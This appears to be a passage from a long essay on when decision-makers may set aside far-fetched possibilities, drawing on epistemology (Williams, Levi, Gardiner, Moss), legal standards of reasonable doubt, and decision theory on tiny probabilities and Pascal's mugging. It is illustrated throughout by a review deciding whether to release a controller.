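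Michael Williams built these ideas into a general account of justification in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001). Williams thinks that many beliefs are acceptable by default, even if the person has not found grounds for them. They stay acceptable until somebody challenges them properly, much as courts presume a defendant innocent. A proper challenge needs a reason for thinking either that the belief is false or that the person came to it in an unreliable way. On this account, sceptics do not challenge beliefs properly, because they keep demanding reasons without giving any.

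The comparison with courts also shows that people choose where to place the burden of proof. Courts presume innocence partly because many people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. In the release example, the loss is 1,000 for releasing a faulty controller and 1 for holding back a sound one, so it would be odd to presume that the controller is safe. Williams allows that people may demand more when mistakes are more serious. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe.

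### Levi on reopening a settled question

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher who drew heavily on Peirce, worked out in detail when someone should reopen a question they regard as closed, mainly in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991). In his theory, a person's *full beliefs* are the claims they treat as settled and use without further inquiry. A possibility is *serious* for that person if and only if it is consistent with all of their full beliefs. The person then divides probability among the serious possibilities.

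Suppose an engineer fully believes that the controller always shuts down when a sensor fails its self-check. For her, the controller continuing to run after a failed self-check is not a serious possibility, and she gives it a probability of zero. If she were only 99% confident that the controller always shuts down, its continuing to run would be a serious possibility with a probability of 1%.

Levi claims that people should regard their full beliefs as certainly true and yet as open to revision. The engineer sees no serious possibility that she is wrong about the shutdown, which means she sees no chance of it. She can still accept that she may change her mind one day. So a colleague who merely reminds her that engineers have often changed their minds has not given her a reason to reopen the question.

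The engineer needs a justification for giving up a full belief because, from her own point of view, she would lose true information for no obvious benefit. She would not be protecting herself from error, because she sees no risk of it. Levi describes two situations in which she should give the belief up, or at least consider doing so.

One reason is a contradiction between new information and what the engineer already believes. She trusts certain routines for taking in new information, such as reading the logs. If a log records that the controller kept running after a failed self-check, her beliefs become inconsistent, and she can no longer use them to judge what is possible. She has to give something up, but it need not be the belief that the controller shuts down, since the clock in the log might have been wrong. She can drop the old belief, drop the new entry, or suspend judgment on both,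 and Levi would have her choose the option that loses the least informational value.

The engineer may also want to test a promising rival hypothesis fairly, even though nothing has contradicted her beliefs. Suppose older controllers have been stopping on cold mornings for years and nobody can explain why. A colleague suggests that one sensor starts up more slowly than the other in the cold, and that the self-check sometimes misses this. The suggestion conflicts with her beliefs, but it would explain the stoppages if it were true. She can't test it fairly while treating it as impossible, because she would have to explain away any result in its favour. So she moves to a neutral position, where she treats both her old view and the suggestion as serious possibilities, and investigates from there. She has no such reason to consider a deceiving demon, because a demon could account for stoppages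 on warm mornings equally well, and so wouldn't explain why they happen on cold ones.

In the release review, Levi's demand for a justification applies to the assumptions behind the chair's safety estimate, such as the one about the self-check. It doesn't apply to the belief that the system is safe, because a chair who is 99% confident of that already treats failure as a serious possibility, and nobody needs permission to discuss it. The demand also has a gap. Levi asks people to justify changes in their beliefs, but not the beliefs they already hold, so a careless company's settled assumptions get the same protection as a careful one's. If the careless company stops reading its logs, it won't notice when they contradict its assumptions.

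### Picking one possibility out of many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gave a statistical version of the demand for reasons in his essay "Privileging the Hypothesis" (2009). In his example, detectives in a city of a million people are investigating a murder and have no clues. One detective proposes that they consider whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it, since it could have been him. Yudkowsky argues that the detective has made a mistake before anyone weighs the evidence, because it takes evidence to pick one person out of a million.

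If each of about a million residents is equally likely to be the murderer, the odds against any one of them, say Snodgrass, are about a million to one. Suppose the detectives then find a clue that is a thousand times more likely to turn up if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Even that excellent clue only reduces the odds against him to about a thousand to one, and they would need a second, independent clue just as strong to reach even odds. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to make Snodgrass worth considering, and a detective who starts with his name has skipped the step of gathering it.

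The engineer could also have described a thousand other faults in as much detail as this one, in which two sensors disagree just after a restart and the controller relies on the broken one. Spending a month on it would be arbitrary if she had picked it at random, but engineers rarely pick at random. As Carter and Pritchard (2016) point out in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives*, when somebody raises a possibility, people normally suppose that the speaker has some reason for thinking it might be real, even if the speaker doesn't state one. Her choice of this fault is therefore weak evidence for it, which gives the chair another reason to ask where she got the idea.

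Yudkowsky's point is easy to misuse. Somebody in the city did commit the murder, and the detectives can't clear the whole population by observing that they have no reason to suspect any particular resident. Likewise, if there are a thousand separate faults, each with a probability of 0.001%, the chance that the controller has at least one of them could be as high as 1%. That is ten times the break-even probability in the release example. The chair may reasonably decline to investigate an arbitrary fault, but this does nothing to show that the system is safe. (Some Bayesians also keep back a share of the probability for hypotheses that nobody has proposed.)

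### When nobody has looked

All these views allow people to dismiss a possibility when there is no reason to believe in it. Longworth distinguishes two readings of this. If people *recognise that there are no reasons* to believe in a possibility, they may plausibly dismiss it. If they merely *do not recognise any*, they may not, because reasons could exist without their knowing. On the first reading the rule is safe but gives little help, since people must already have found out that there are no reasons. On the second it would be very convenient, but people would benefit from not looking for reasons.

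Longworth refers to an example by Thompson Clarke that Barry Stroud made well known. Wartime volunteers learn to identify aircraft from a manual. When they see all the features listed for a certain enemy type, they report that type. But a rarer type has the same features. The manual omits it because it is less dangerous and including it would make the job too hard. A volunteer who follows the manual perfectly has no reason to suspect that the aircraft overhead is the rarer type, and has answered every challenge the manual contains. Even so, Stroud argues, the volunteer doesn't know which type it is. The manual may still be sensible, but that is because the people who wrote it knew about the rarer aircraft and judged that it mattered less. Reviewers who inherit a checklist without knowing what was left out don't have that assurance.

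People can also overlook reasons that they ought to have seen. Carter and Pritchard imagine Zula, who sees a zebra at the zoo. Signs beside the enclosure falsely say that the animals are disguised mules, but Zula is inattentive and walks past them. Carter and Pritchard argue that she no longer knows that she is looking at a zebra. If she had read the signs, she would have needed a reason to reject their claim, and she still needs one even though she missed them through inattention. The same would apply to a company that had stopped reading its customers' complaints.

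Sometimes the evidence is available but nobody present can interpret it. Hawke describes Mica, who is looking through a bird book in Italian, which she can't read. She recognises a canary in a photograph and sees that it is red. In the example, wild canaries always have yellowish-green plumage, so the colour shows that the bird is domestic. Mica doesn't know what colour wild canaries are, so she can't draw that conclusion. Similarly, the test data in a release review may contain a warning that only someone who worked on the previous controller would notice. If that person is absent, the others may honestly say that they see no reason for concern.

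A person can give a good reason to take a possibility seriously and still be ignored because of prejudice. In *An Epistemic Injustice Critique of Austin's Ordinary Language Epistemology*, Pearlman describes a birdwatching group in which John identifies a bird as a cardinal. Suzie tells him that it must be a scarlet tanager because it has black wings. This is the kind of challenge Austin asks for, since it names an alternative and cites a feature that distinguishes the two birds. But Suzie has a physical disability, and John wrongly assumes that she also has a mental one, so he ignores her and records the bird as a cardinal. Pearlman objects that Austin lets ordinary practice determine what counts as a good reason for dismissing someone, when people often accept prejudices as good reasons.

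Pearlman's first remedy is to require that a reason for dismissing a challenge be a specific fact about the world. This rules out John's reason, because his belief about Suzie is false, but it does not resolve a case that Ralph DiFranco put to her. A logic professor doubts that a woman who wants to enrol in his course will do well, because he has noticed that women tend to do badly in it. His record of past results is accurate, but the women may have done badly because he neglects and discourages them. Managers can make the same mistake when they say that a contractor's earlier warnings came to nothing, so the chair should ask whether anybody investigated those warnings.

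People can also dismiss a warning by taking far-fetched possibilities too seriously. Gardiner imagines a village in which eight children separately accuse a priest of molesting them. The elders take seriously the idea that the children have conspired against him, although children almost never do this. The children can't prove that they didn't conspire, so the elders don't believe them. Here the demand for a reason should count against the elders, who have no reason to suspect a conspiracy. Longworth quotes J. M. Hinton's remark that people need reasons for believing that something is *not* known just as they need reasons for believing that it is, which helps to keep the demand fair. A chair who asks the engineer for a reason to suspect the controller should therefore expect to give a reason for trusting it.

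### An anonymous tip

In another of Gardiner's examples, the claim is that a classroom is safe, and the possibility is that someone called Ted is planning a shooting there today. Normally nobody would need to consider this, but then an anonymous tip names Ted. Gardiner says the police can't then disregard the possibility, even if Ted has no such plan and never would have. What the police should take seriously depends on their evidence, and evidence can be misleading, so they are right to investigate even if the investigation clears Ted.

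A tip can be worth checking even if it is probably false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance that Ted was planning an attack was one in a million before the tip, and that a tip like this is a thousand times more likely if he is planning one than if he is not. The chance is now about one in a thousand. He is almost certainly innocent, but a shooting is so terrible, and checking is so easy, that the police should check. If hoaxes are common and the tip is only ten times more likely when there is a real plan, the chance rises only to about one in 100,000. The police might still check, but the case for evacuating the school would be much weaker.

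Evidence for a possibility also changes what it takes to answer it. Carter and Pritchard think that if someone merely asks Zula about disguised mules, she can rely on general knowledge about zoos, as Vogel's visitor did. If a zoo employee tells her that this animal is a mule, that knowledge may no longer be enough, and she may need to address the employee's grounds. Similarly, the previous controller's ten years of service may be enough to answer a bare question about sensors. But if the engineer produces a log in which two sensors disagreed after a restart, the chair needs an explanation of that log.

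Repetition makes it harder to judge whether to take a possibility seriously. Gardiner describes a husband who wants his wife to think that her sister visits only for money. He asks his wife whether any cash is missing from her purse, and remarks that the sister may be in debt again. If his wife has reason to trust him, such questions can add up to evidence even if he says nothing false, and she may then have to take seriously an idea she was previously right to ignore. People in a meeting can partly guard against this by tracing each concern to its source. If five people raise the sensor fault because they all heard about it from the same engineer, the chair has only one person's evidence.

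### What a clean test shows

If the engineer can give no reason, the chair may still order a test. The earlier calculation for a clean result follows a general formula. Write *p* for the probability of the fault before the test, and *d* for the chance that the test would detect a real one. If the test never gives a false alarm, a clean result leaves a probability of

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The top of the fraction is the chance that the fault is real and the test misses it. The bottom is the total chance of a clean result. The results below are for a prior probability of 1% and the release example's break-even point of about 0.1%.

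| What the engineers did | Probability that the fault is real | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a test that would catch it 95% of the time | 0.05% | Release |
| Ran a test that would catch it 20% of the time | 0.8% | Wait |
| Ran no test | 1% | Wait |

In the first two rows, the engineers can truthfully report that they tested for the fault and found nothing, but the weak test gave them almost no evidence against it.

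Repeating a weak test helps only if each run has a new chance of catching the fault. Passing eleven independent tests that each catch the fault 20% of the time would bring the probability of the fault below the break-even point. But if the test misses the fault because it never makes the sensors disagree, running it eleven times is no better than running it once.

The engineers may also be wrong about how good their test is. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it works as designed and catches the fault 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it can't detect this fault at all. The overall chance of missing a real fault is then 14.5%, not 5%, and a clean result leaves a probability of about 0.15%. That is back above the break-even point. A modest doubt about the test has changed the decision, so the chair should ask how anyone knows that the test would have caught the fault. The best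 answer is that the engineers deliberately put the fault into a spare controller and the test found it. (Even this may not be enough if the system can recognise that it is being tested.)

### What counts as a reason

The engineer does not have to show that the fault is likely. She needs to offer something that makes it more probable than the many other faults she could have described, or that shows the meeting's estimate to rest on a mistake. Four kinds of reason are worth asking for:

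- A mechanism, meaning an account of how the failure would happen, step by step. The engineer might explain that one sensor takes two seconds longer to start and that the controller reads both after one second. Ingenious people can invent mechanisms for almost anything, so the chair should ask which steps somebody has checked. A mechanism is most useful when it tells the engineers what to test.
- A precedent, such as the same failure in an older controller or a competitor's product. The chair should ask how often the failure occurred and over how many years of use, and whether the new design has removed the cause.
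- A warning sign in this system, such as an odd log entry, an unexplained stoppage or a complaint. It can matter even if it probably has an innocent explanation, as the anonymous tip does. Somebody should find that explanation, and general reassurance about the system is not a substitute for it.
- A competent dissenter. Gardiner thinks it can be stubborn to ignore a possibility that many other competent people take seriously, and even one person's judgment is some evidence if she knows the system well. She may have noticed something that she can't yet put into words. The chair should ask her what she would expect to see if she were right, and give her the time and access to look for it.

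## How courts tell jurors to treat far-fetched doubts

Defence lawyers raise possibilities because that is their job, whether or not they believe them, and jurors must decide which ones to set aside. In most English-speaking countries, jurors may convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt *beyond reasonable doubt*. They may set aside an unreasonable doubt even if no evidence excludes it.

Lewis imagines a murder trial in which the jurors properly ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, even though convicting an innocent person would be disastrous. In a second version, the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. The jurors then have reason to give the possibility a slightly higher degree of belief, and they can no longer ignore it. Nobody saw a dog fire the shot in either version, so the difference comes entirely from background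 facts.

Lewis's example of the defence lawyer is harder, because under his Rule of Attention the jurors can't properly ignore a far-fetched story while the lawyer keeps them thinking about it. A court can hardly rely on jurors to forget what they have just heard, so judges tell them that they may think about such a story and still convict.

### What judges say about reasonable doubt

In *Hopt v. Utah* (1887), the US Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction. Justice Stephen Field wrote that people with speculative minds can almost always suggest some way the most convincing proof might be wrong, and that such possibilities should not lead jurors astray. The trial judge had told the jurors that they had no reasonable doubt if they felt an "abiding conviction" of guilt, strong enough to act on in the most important matters of their own lives.

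The Supreme Court considered two more murder convictions in *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994). The Nebraska judge had contrasted a reasonable doubt with one that comes from mere possibility, bare imagination or fanciful conjecture. He had added that a reasonable doubt could come from the prosecution's lack of evidence. The Supreme Court criticised some of the two trial judges' wording but upheld both convictions.

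The remark about a lack of evidence limits what judges mean by a "mere possibility". A defence lawyer who points out that the police never checked an alibi has no evidence that the alibi is true, but still gives the jurors a reason to doubt the prosecution's case. Similarly, the engineer may have no evidence of the sensor fault, but she can point out that nobody ran the test that would have exposed it.

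Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in a separate opinion in *Victor*, criticised comparing reasonable doubt to the doubts people have when making important personal decisions. People take large risks when they choose a spouse, a job or a place to live, so their willingness to act doesn't show that they have no reasonable doubt. She preferred a model instruction that tells jurors to acquit if they think there is a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. That instruction is easier to understand, but jurors must still decide which possibilities are real.

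Some courts prefer not to define reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held in *Victor* that the Constitution neither requires nor forbids a definition, and the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin tells trial judges not to attempt one. The Supreme Court has overturned a conviction because of a faulty definition. In *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990), the trial judge had equated a reasonable doubt with "grave uncertainty", among other phrases, so the jurors might have thought they should convict despite a lesser doubt that was still reasonable.

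### Whether proof requires knowledge

Sarah Moss, the philosopher who discussed the consultant and the administrative assistant, proposed in 2023 that legal proof requires knowledge. On her view, jurors know that a defendant is guilty only if they can rule out the relevant possibilities of innocence. A claim can be very probable without anyone knowing it. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Moss argues that her proposal would explain why reasonable doubt is hard to define. Knowledge is also hard to define.

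Moss imagines a judge who tells the jurors that governments do sometimes frame people, but that they should ignore this possibility and any others that would be unreasonable to consider. If they can then truly say they know the defendant is guilty, they should convict. Moss thinks this instruction could defeat its own purpose, because describing a conspiracy may lead the jurors to take it seriously, and they may then be unable to say they know the defendant is guilty. A judge who only reminds them about reasonable doubt doesn't run that risk.

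Moss also discusses an instruction from a burglary trial in Mississippi. The judge told the jurors they didn't have to know that the defendant was guilty, as long as they believed it beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Nobles v. State* (1970), the state's supreme court condemned the instruction. Moss agrees with the court, because she thinks contrasting the two standards draws attention to the very doubts that jurors should set aside. But the court objected for a different reason. It thought the prosecution was trying to overcome the jurors' natural caution and so make it too easy to convict. Two years earlier, it had said that an instruction of this sort stated the law correctly, although judges would do better not to give it. The court therefore seems not to have thought that proof requires knowledge.

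A 2024 reply to Moss compares two sentences a juror might say. The first is "I know she is guilty, though my evidence doesn't rule out the unreasonable doubt that the government framed her." This sounds odd, and Lewis would say it is false. The second is "The evidence proves her guilt beyond reasonable doubt, though it doesn't rule out unreasonable doubts, such as that the government framed her." This sounds fine. So even if naming a doubt can destroy knowledge, it doesn't make an unreasonable doubt reasonable, since otherwise nobody could give an example of an unreasonable doubt.

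Moss could still be right that the imagined judge should not mention the conspiracy, because an example of an unreasonable doubt may distract jurors even though it doesn't change what the law requires of them. Similarly, a child learning to cycle may look at a pole and crash because a parent said not to look at it.

Moss's account also has trouble with convincing but misleading evidence. Suppose someone plants flawless evidence against an innocent woman, and the jurors examine it carefully and convict her. They don't know she is guilty, because she isn't, so on Moss's view the prosecution has not proved its case. Yet the jurors may have followed their instructions perfectly. As with the Rule of Actuality, jurors can't use a standard that depends on the truth in this way to decide which verdict to give.

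### A 4% possibility that blocks a verdict

Moss's view does better with a puzzle about statistics that the legal scholar Charles Nesson discussed in 1979. Twenty-five prisoners are exercising in a yard when 24 of them attack a guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner stayed out of it. The prosecutor picks one of the 25 at random and charges him. (In another version, 99 out of 100 prisoners take part.)

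The probability that the prisoner is guilty is 24/25, or 96%. Gardiner notes in *The Reasonable and the Relevant* that people often equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with a probability of about 90% or 95%. By that measure the jury should convict him, but most people who consider the case think it should not. They would be more willing to convict on the word of an eyewitness, even if eyewitnesses were wrong at least 4% of the time. So something other than its probability must make the possibility that he is innocent relevant. Moss can say that the jurors don't know that he took part.

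Civil cases are harder for Moss to explain, because the claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not. If 1,000 people attend a concert but the organiser sold only 499 tickets, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the audience got in without paying is 50.1%. Even so, it seems wrong to make that person pay damages. Moss holds that a civil court must *know* that the claim is more likely than not, so she has to explain why the court doesn't know this when simple arithmetic seems to establish it.

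She bases her explanation on the same moral norm as her verdict on the consultant. Under this norm, which she calls the *rule of consideration*, people should often keep in mind that someone may be an exception to the statistics. The court should consider that this defendant may be much less likely to sneak into a concert than most of the audience. It can't rule that out, so it doesn't know that he probably sneaked in.

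In *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, Smartt (2020) argues that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on this rule, and that there are several reasons to doubt the rule. He thinks it is unclear whether the account is plausible or attractive without it. One reason for doubt is Gardiner's earlier objection that people could avoid this obstacle to knowledge by never considering the exception.

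Even if the rule is right, it may apply only to people. Moss herself suggests that falsely profiling a person may be morally different from falsely profiling an object or a company. Judging a controller by the record of its production batch does not wrong the controller, though the chair of a release review may have other reasons to distrust that record.

### Three rings of doubt

Gardiner's proposal uses no numerical thresholds. She sorts the ways a legal claim could be false into three concentric rings, with the most ordinary in the middle. The civil standard just described, which American lawyers call the *preponderance of the evidence*, requires evidence that addresses the possibilities in the innermost ring. An intermediate standard, *clear and convincing evidence*, which some courts use in child custody cases, requires evidence that addresses the second ring as well. Proof beyond reasonable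 doubt must address all three, and she treats possibilities outside them as too fanciful to matter.

In her main example, a woman claims that a builder made an agreement with her, and he denies it. The table shows how the evidence she needs grows with the standard. (Gardiner treats the case as criminal for the last row.)

| Standard | Doubts to address | Evidence that addresses them |
|---|---|---|
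| Preponderance of the evidence | She misunderstood him or mistook his enthusiasm for a promise | A contract with his signature |
| Clear and convincing evidence | She forged the signature or tricked him into signing | His secretary's testimony that he said that morning he would sign |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | He changed his mind and she forged the signature, or the secretary is lying for money | A notary's stamp, and a sworn statement that the notary has records of the signing |

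The notary could still be conspiring with the other two. Gardiner thinks the court may normally disregard that possibility, but not in a society where officials are often corrupt. If police officers sometimes plant drugs on people, the possibility that they did so in a particular case raises reasonable doubt.

As in Gardiner's account of acting on evidence, how remote a possibility is depends on whether people *ought* to consider it, not on whether they happen to be thinking about it. Otherwise it could become easier to prove a Black defendant guilty because prejudiced jurors have never considered that he might be innocent.

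The rings also help with the case of the prisoners. The charge would most obviously be false if this man was the one who stayed out of the attack, and the statistics do nothing to address that possibility. Testimony from an eyewitness who saw him hit the guard would address it, though the jurors should still ask about the light and the distance, because witnesses often misidentify people.

Evidence can address a doubt without making the claim more probable. In another of Gardiner's examples, Sarah, a voter, is following an American election. One website, which relies mainly on surveys taken before voting began, gives her party a 75% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Another gives it only 65% but also uses exit polls, turnout figures and early results. Gardiner argues that Sarah can reasonably be more pleased by the second estimate because it rests on much more evidence. By the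 same reasoning, a company should prefer an estimate based on thorough tests to a slightly more favourable guess.

Gardiner leaves the exact thresholds open here too, but courts can draw on precedent, legal training and long experience of how people lie and make mistakes. Reviewers of a new kind of machine have much less to draw on, so they may find it harder to agree on which doubts are fanciful.

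### Evidence about this case

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, fit the idea of relevant alternatives into ordinary probability. They point out that evidence only makes an alternative less probable and never rules it out completely. The alternatives that matter in a trial are those that compete with the specific charge, for example that the defendant was elsewhere that night or that someone else broke the window. Evidence that someone tends to commit burglaries doesn't obviously make either alternative less probable.

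Suppose that people with burglary convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of its population. A defendant's earlier conviction then seems to multiply the odds of guilt by about 80. Di Bello and colleagues reply that this figure shows only that the defendant is more likely to commit *some* burglary. In another of their examples, previous offenders commit about 74% of burglaries overall, but only 40% of daytime burglaries in wealthy areas. A court trying a burglary of that kind would be wrong to use the 74% figure.

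They conclude that such a record is no evidence, or at most very weak evidence, that the defendant committed this particular burglary. That seems too strong. If previous offenders are still 1% of the population, the figure of 40% would multiply the odds by about 40. Their example works better as a warning against relying on averages. It also doesn't explain why a jury should acquit the prisoner, whose case they don't count as profiling because being in the yard has only an incidental connection with the attack.

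Similarly, the previous controller's ten years of service provide little evidence about the engineer's scenario if that controller's sensors almost never disagreed after a restart.

### What other decision-makers can borrow

People outside the courts can also consider a far-fetched possibility and decide it doesn't matter. They can ask, as Gardiner does, whether such things tend to happen and whether the evidence addresses the ordinary ways of being wrong. But some features of a trial exist because one side is asking the state to punish somebody.

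In any criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt. As Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, a court must acquit if it finds that the criminal standard has not been met. The chair of a release review has no such rule to follow unless the company has adopted one. If the company presumed the controller safe, as courts presume a defendant innocent, missing evidence would count in favour of releasing it.

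A jury also has fewer options than the chair. Jurors who agree normally have to find the defendant guilty or not guilty, although Ross (2024) discusses whether courts should use more fine-grained verdicts. The chair can release the controller to a few customers, require someone to watch each restart, or wait a week.

The chair can also use statistics that would be useless for convicting someone. Suppose exactly one of 25 controllers has a faulty sensor and nobody knows which. Each controller then has a 4% probability of a fault, and the chair can use that number directly in the calculation. It is about forty times the break-even probability in the release example, so waiting is better. If a failure caused a loss of only 10 units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be about 9%, and releasing a controller would be better.

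Jurors generally have to decide on the evidence the two sides present. They can't order a search for camera footage to find out whether the prisoner stayed by the wall, and if the prosecution hasn't produced any, they should acquit. The chair, by contrast, can have all 25 sensors tested.

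## How improbable a possibility must be

Suppose the engineers agree that the probability of the sensor fault is about 0.05%, half the break-even figure in the release example. Releasing the controller then has a positive expected value, and the chair might conclude that the fault is improbable enough to set aside. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what the chair could do besides releasing or waiting.

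### When an omission changes nothing

Someone who wants the highest expected value may leave out a possibility if including it would not change which available option is best. If the possibility has a probability of 0.05%, releasing has an expected value of 1 − 1,001 × 0.0005, or about 0.50, and waiting has an expected value of 0. If these are the only options, leaving the possibility out does no harm, because the chair releases either way.

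A scenario can be too improbable to stop a release and still be worth testing for. Suppose the engineers could run a perfect test at a cost of 0.1. There is a 99.95% chance that they find no fault, in which case the company releases the controller and gains 1. If they find the fault, the company waits and gets 0. This plan is worth about 0.90 after subtracting the cost of the test, so the chair should order it. A chair who had put the probability of the fault at zero would have thought the test a waste of money.

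More generally, suppose a test catches a real fault with probability *d* and never gives a false alarm. If the chair would otherwise release the controller, the test saves 1,000 units with probability *pd*, so it is worth running if it costs less than 1,000*pd*. A perfect test that costs 0.1 units is worth running once *p* exceeds 0.01%, a tenth of the break-even figure. If *p* is 0.05%, a test with the same cost that catches only one real fault in five would save, on average, as much as it costs.

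| Probability of the fault | Release now | Wait | Run the perfect test, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1% | −9.01 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 95% | −950 | 0 | −0.05 |

The chair may set the fault aside only in the first row. In the last row, the fault is so probable that the company should wait without paying for a test.

This may seem circular, since the chair has to include the fault to find out whether including it matters. But a rough upper limit is often enough. If even the most worried engineer puts the fault at no more than 0.005%, no precaution against it can save more than 0.05 on average. If every precaution costs more than that, the chair can stop there without agreeing on a figure. (The upper limit may itself be mistaken, of course.)

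Leaving out a possibility may be harmless in one decision but harmful in another. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding a possibility affects every act to which it is relevant, so people who give it a probability of zero will refuse any bet on it. Suppose a line in the manual would prevent the sensor fault and cost 0.01 to print. If the fault has a probability of 0.005%, the line saves 0.05 on average, so the company should print it, even though the chair was right to leave the fault out when deciding whether to release.

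### Pascal's mugging and the appeal of a threshold

The expected-value test sets no probability below which a possibility can be ignored regardless of the stakes. If the possible loss were a billion units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be about one in a billion. A colleague who wants to stop the release could therefore describe worse and worse disasters until even a tiny probability justified stopping it.

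Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he refuses. Smith doesn't believe the stranger, but he can't conclusively rule out the threat. If the probability that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a billion, and the strike would kill several billion people, then refusing leads to several deaths on average. That is surely worse than losing a wallet, so by this calculation Smith should hand it over. He could insist that the probability is only one in a hundred billion. But the death toll leaves out the suffering of the survivors and all the people who would never be born, and counting them could offset the lower probability.

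In Nick Bostrom's earlier version, the mugger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for ten livres. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, explains that if Pascal assigns a positive probability to the mugger being able to deliver any finite reward, the mugger can keep raising the offer until it is worth accepting. Some writers dispute this, because exaggerating would not help the mugger if every tenfold increase in the promise made it less than a tenth as credible. That may well be how people should treat a stranger's boasts, but they would need some reason to think credibility always falls that fast.

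Martin Smith has a second reason for wanting to ignore small risks. Some people think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person to spare any number of others a mild headache. If every headache is equally bad, they can represent this view in an expected-value calculation only by treating a death as infinitely bad. But any positive probability of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so they would have to refuse to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because they might kill someone on the way. A company that says no amount of money is worth a life has the same difficulty, since almost any machine could conceivably kill somebody.

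A negligibility threshold would deal with both problems. This is a fixed probability below which people treat a possibility as if it could not happen, however much is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in the eighteenth century because of a puzzle about gambling. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2 for the first, ¼ × $4 for the second, and so on), so the total is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. If the player ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000, only the first thirteen flips count, and the game is worth about $13.

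The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from the French naturalist Buffon. According to Kosonen, he chose it because it was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it.

More recently, *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (Nicholas Smith, 2014) and *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) have defended ignoring small probabilities. As Kosonen reports, Nicholas Smith thinks people may ignore them but don't have to, and that the threshold may differ between situations. Monton thinks people *should* ignore them, because in cases like the mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up needlessly "poor and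 on death's door". He suggests a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting tails fifty times in a row, but lets people choose somewhat different figures.

These figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, and neither extreme would help the chair much. Monton's threshold is too low to let anyone dismiss the story told by Martin Smith's mugger, which had a probability of one in a billion, and it would certainly never excuse anyone from thinking about a sensor. Buffon's threshold would let the chair dismiss the mugger's story, but if a failure meant losing a million units instead of a thousand, it would also let the chair ignore a fault with a probability of 0.009%. The chair would then be accepting an expected loss of 90 units to gain 1.

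Buffon's reason for his figure is also weaker than it looks. A man of 56 may ignore the chance that he will die today partly because there is little he can easily do about it before tonight. If his risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 every day, he would have about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. That is a good reason to make a will, but he would never make one if he applied the threshold to each day's risk separately.

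Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* instead defends the practice by appealing to the limits of people's evidence. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger is honest from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so it seems odd to let the difference decide what to do. The complaint about false precision is sensible, but it supports rounding down only when every reasonable estimate is too low to matter. If the engineers can't tell whether the probability of the sensor fault is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 500, they have no reason to treat it as zero rather than 1 in 500.

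### Problems with ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to delete every outcome with a probability below it, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculate the expected value as usual. The result then depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) point out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that one could describe a guaranteed gift of a year of happy life as a trillion slightly different outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold. Similarly, an engineer could divide the sensor fault by the exact second when it happens, and each version would then fall below the threshold.

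A partial repair is to treat outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. The exact second in which the machine fails usually doesn't matter, so failures at different seconds would count as one outcome. The repair fails in a case Kosonen describes, in which a dart could land anywhere on a board and every point has a different prize. Each prize has a probability of zero, but nobody should ignore all of them.

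Another objection is that people who use a threshold may fail to prefer an option that can only turn out better. Suppose that two versions of the controller cost the same, but one also prevents a deadly fault with a probability just below the threshold. The safer version is obviously better, but a buyer who deletes the fault will rate the two versions equally. The buyer could use the deleted outcomes to break ties, and would then choose correctly. Kosonen shows that this isn't enough, with an example in which the threshold is 3%:

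| | 49% chance | 1% chance | Another 1% chance | Another 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Lottery B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Lottery B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the chance of winning $100 is 1% in A and 2% in B, so a person with this threshold deletes that prize from both. This leaves A with a 50% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing, and B with an equal chance of each. When the remaining probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, A has an expected value of about $5.05 and B has one of $5. The two are not tied, so the person chooses A, the worse lottery.

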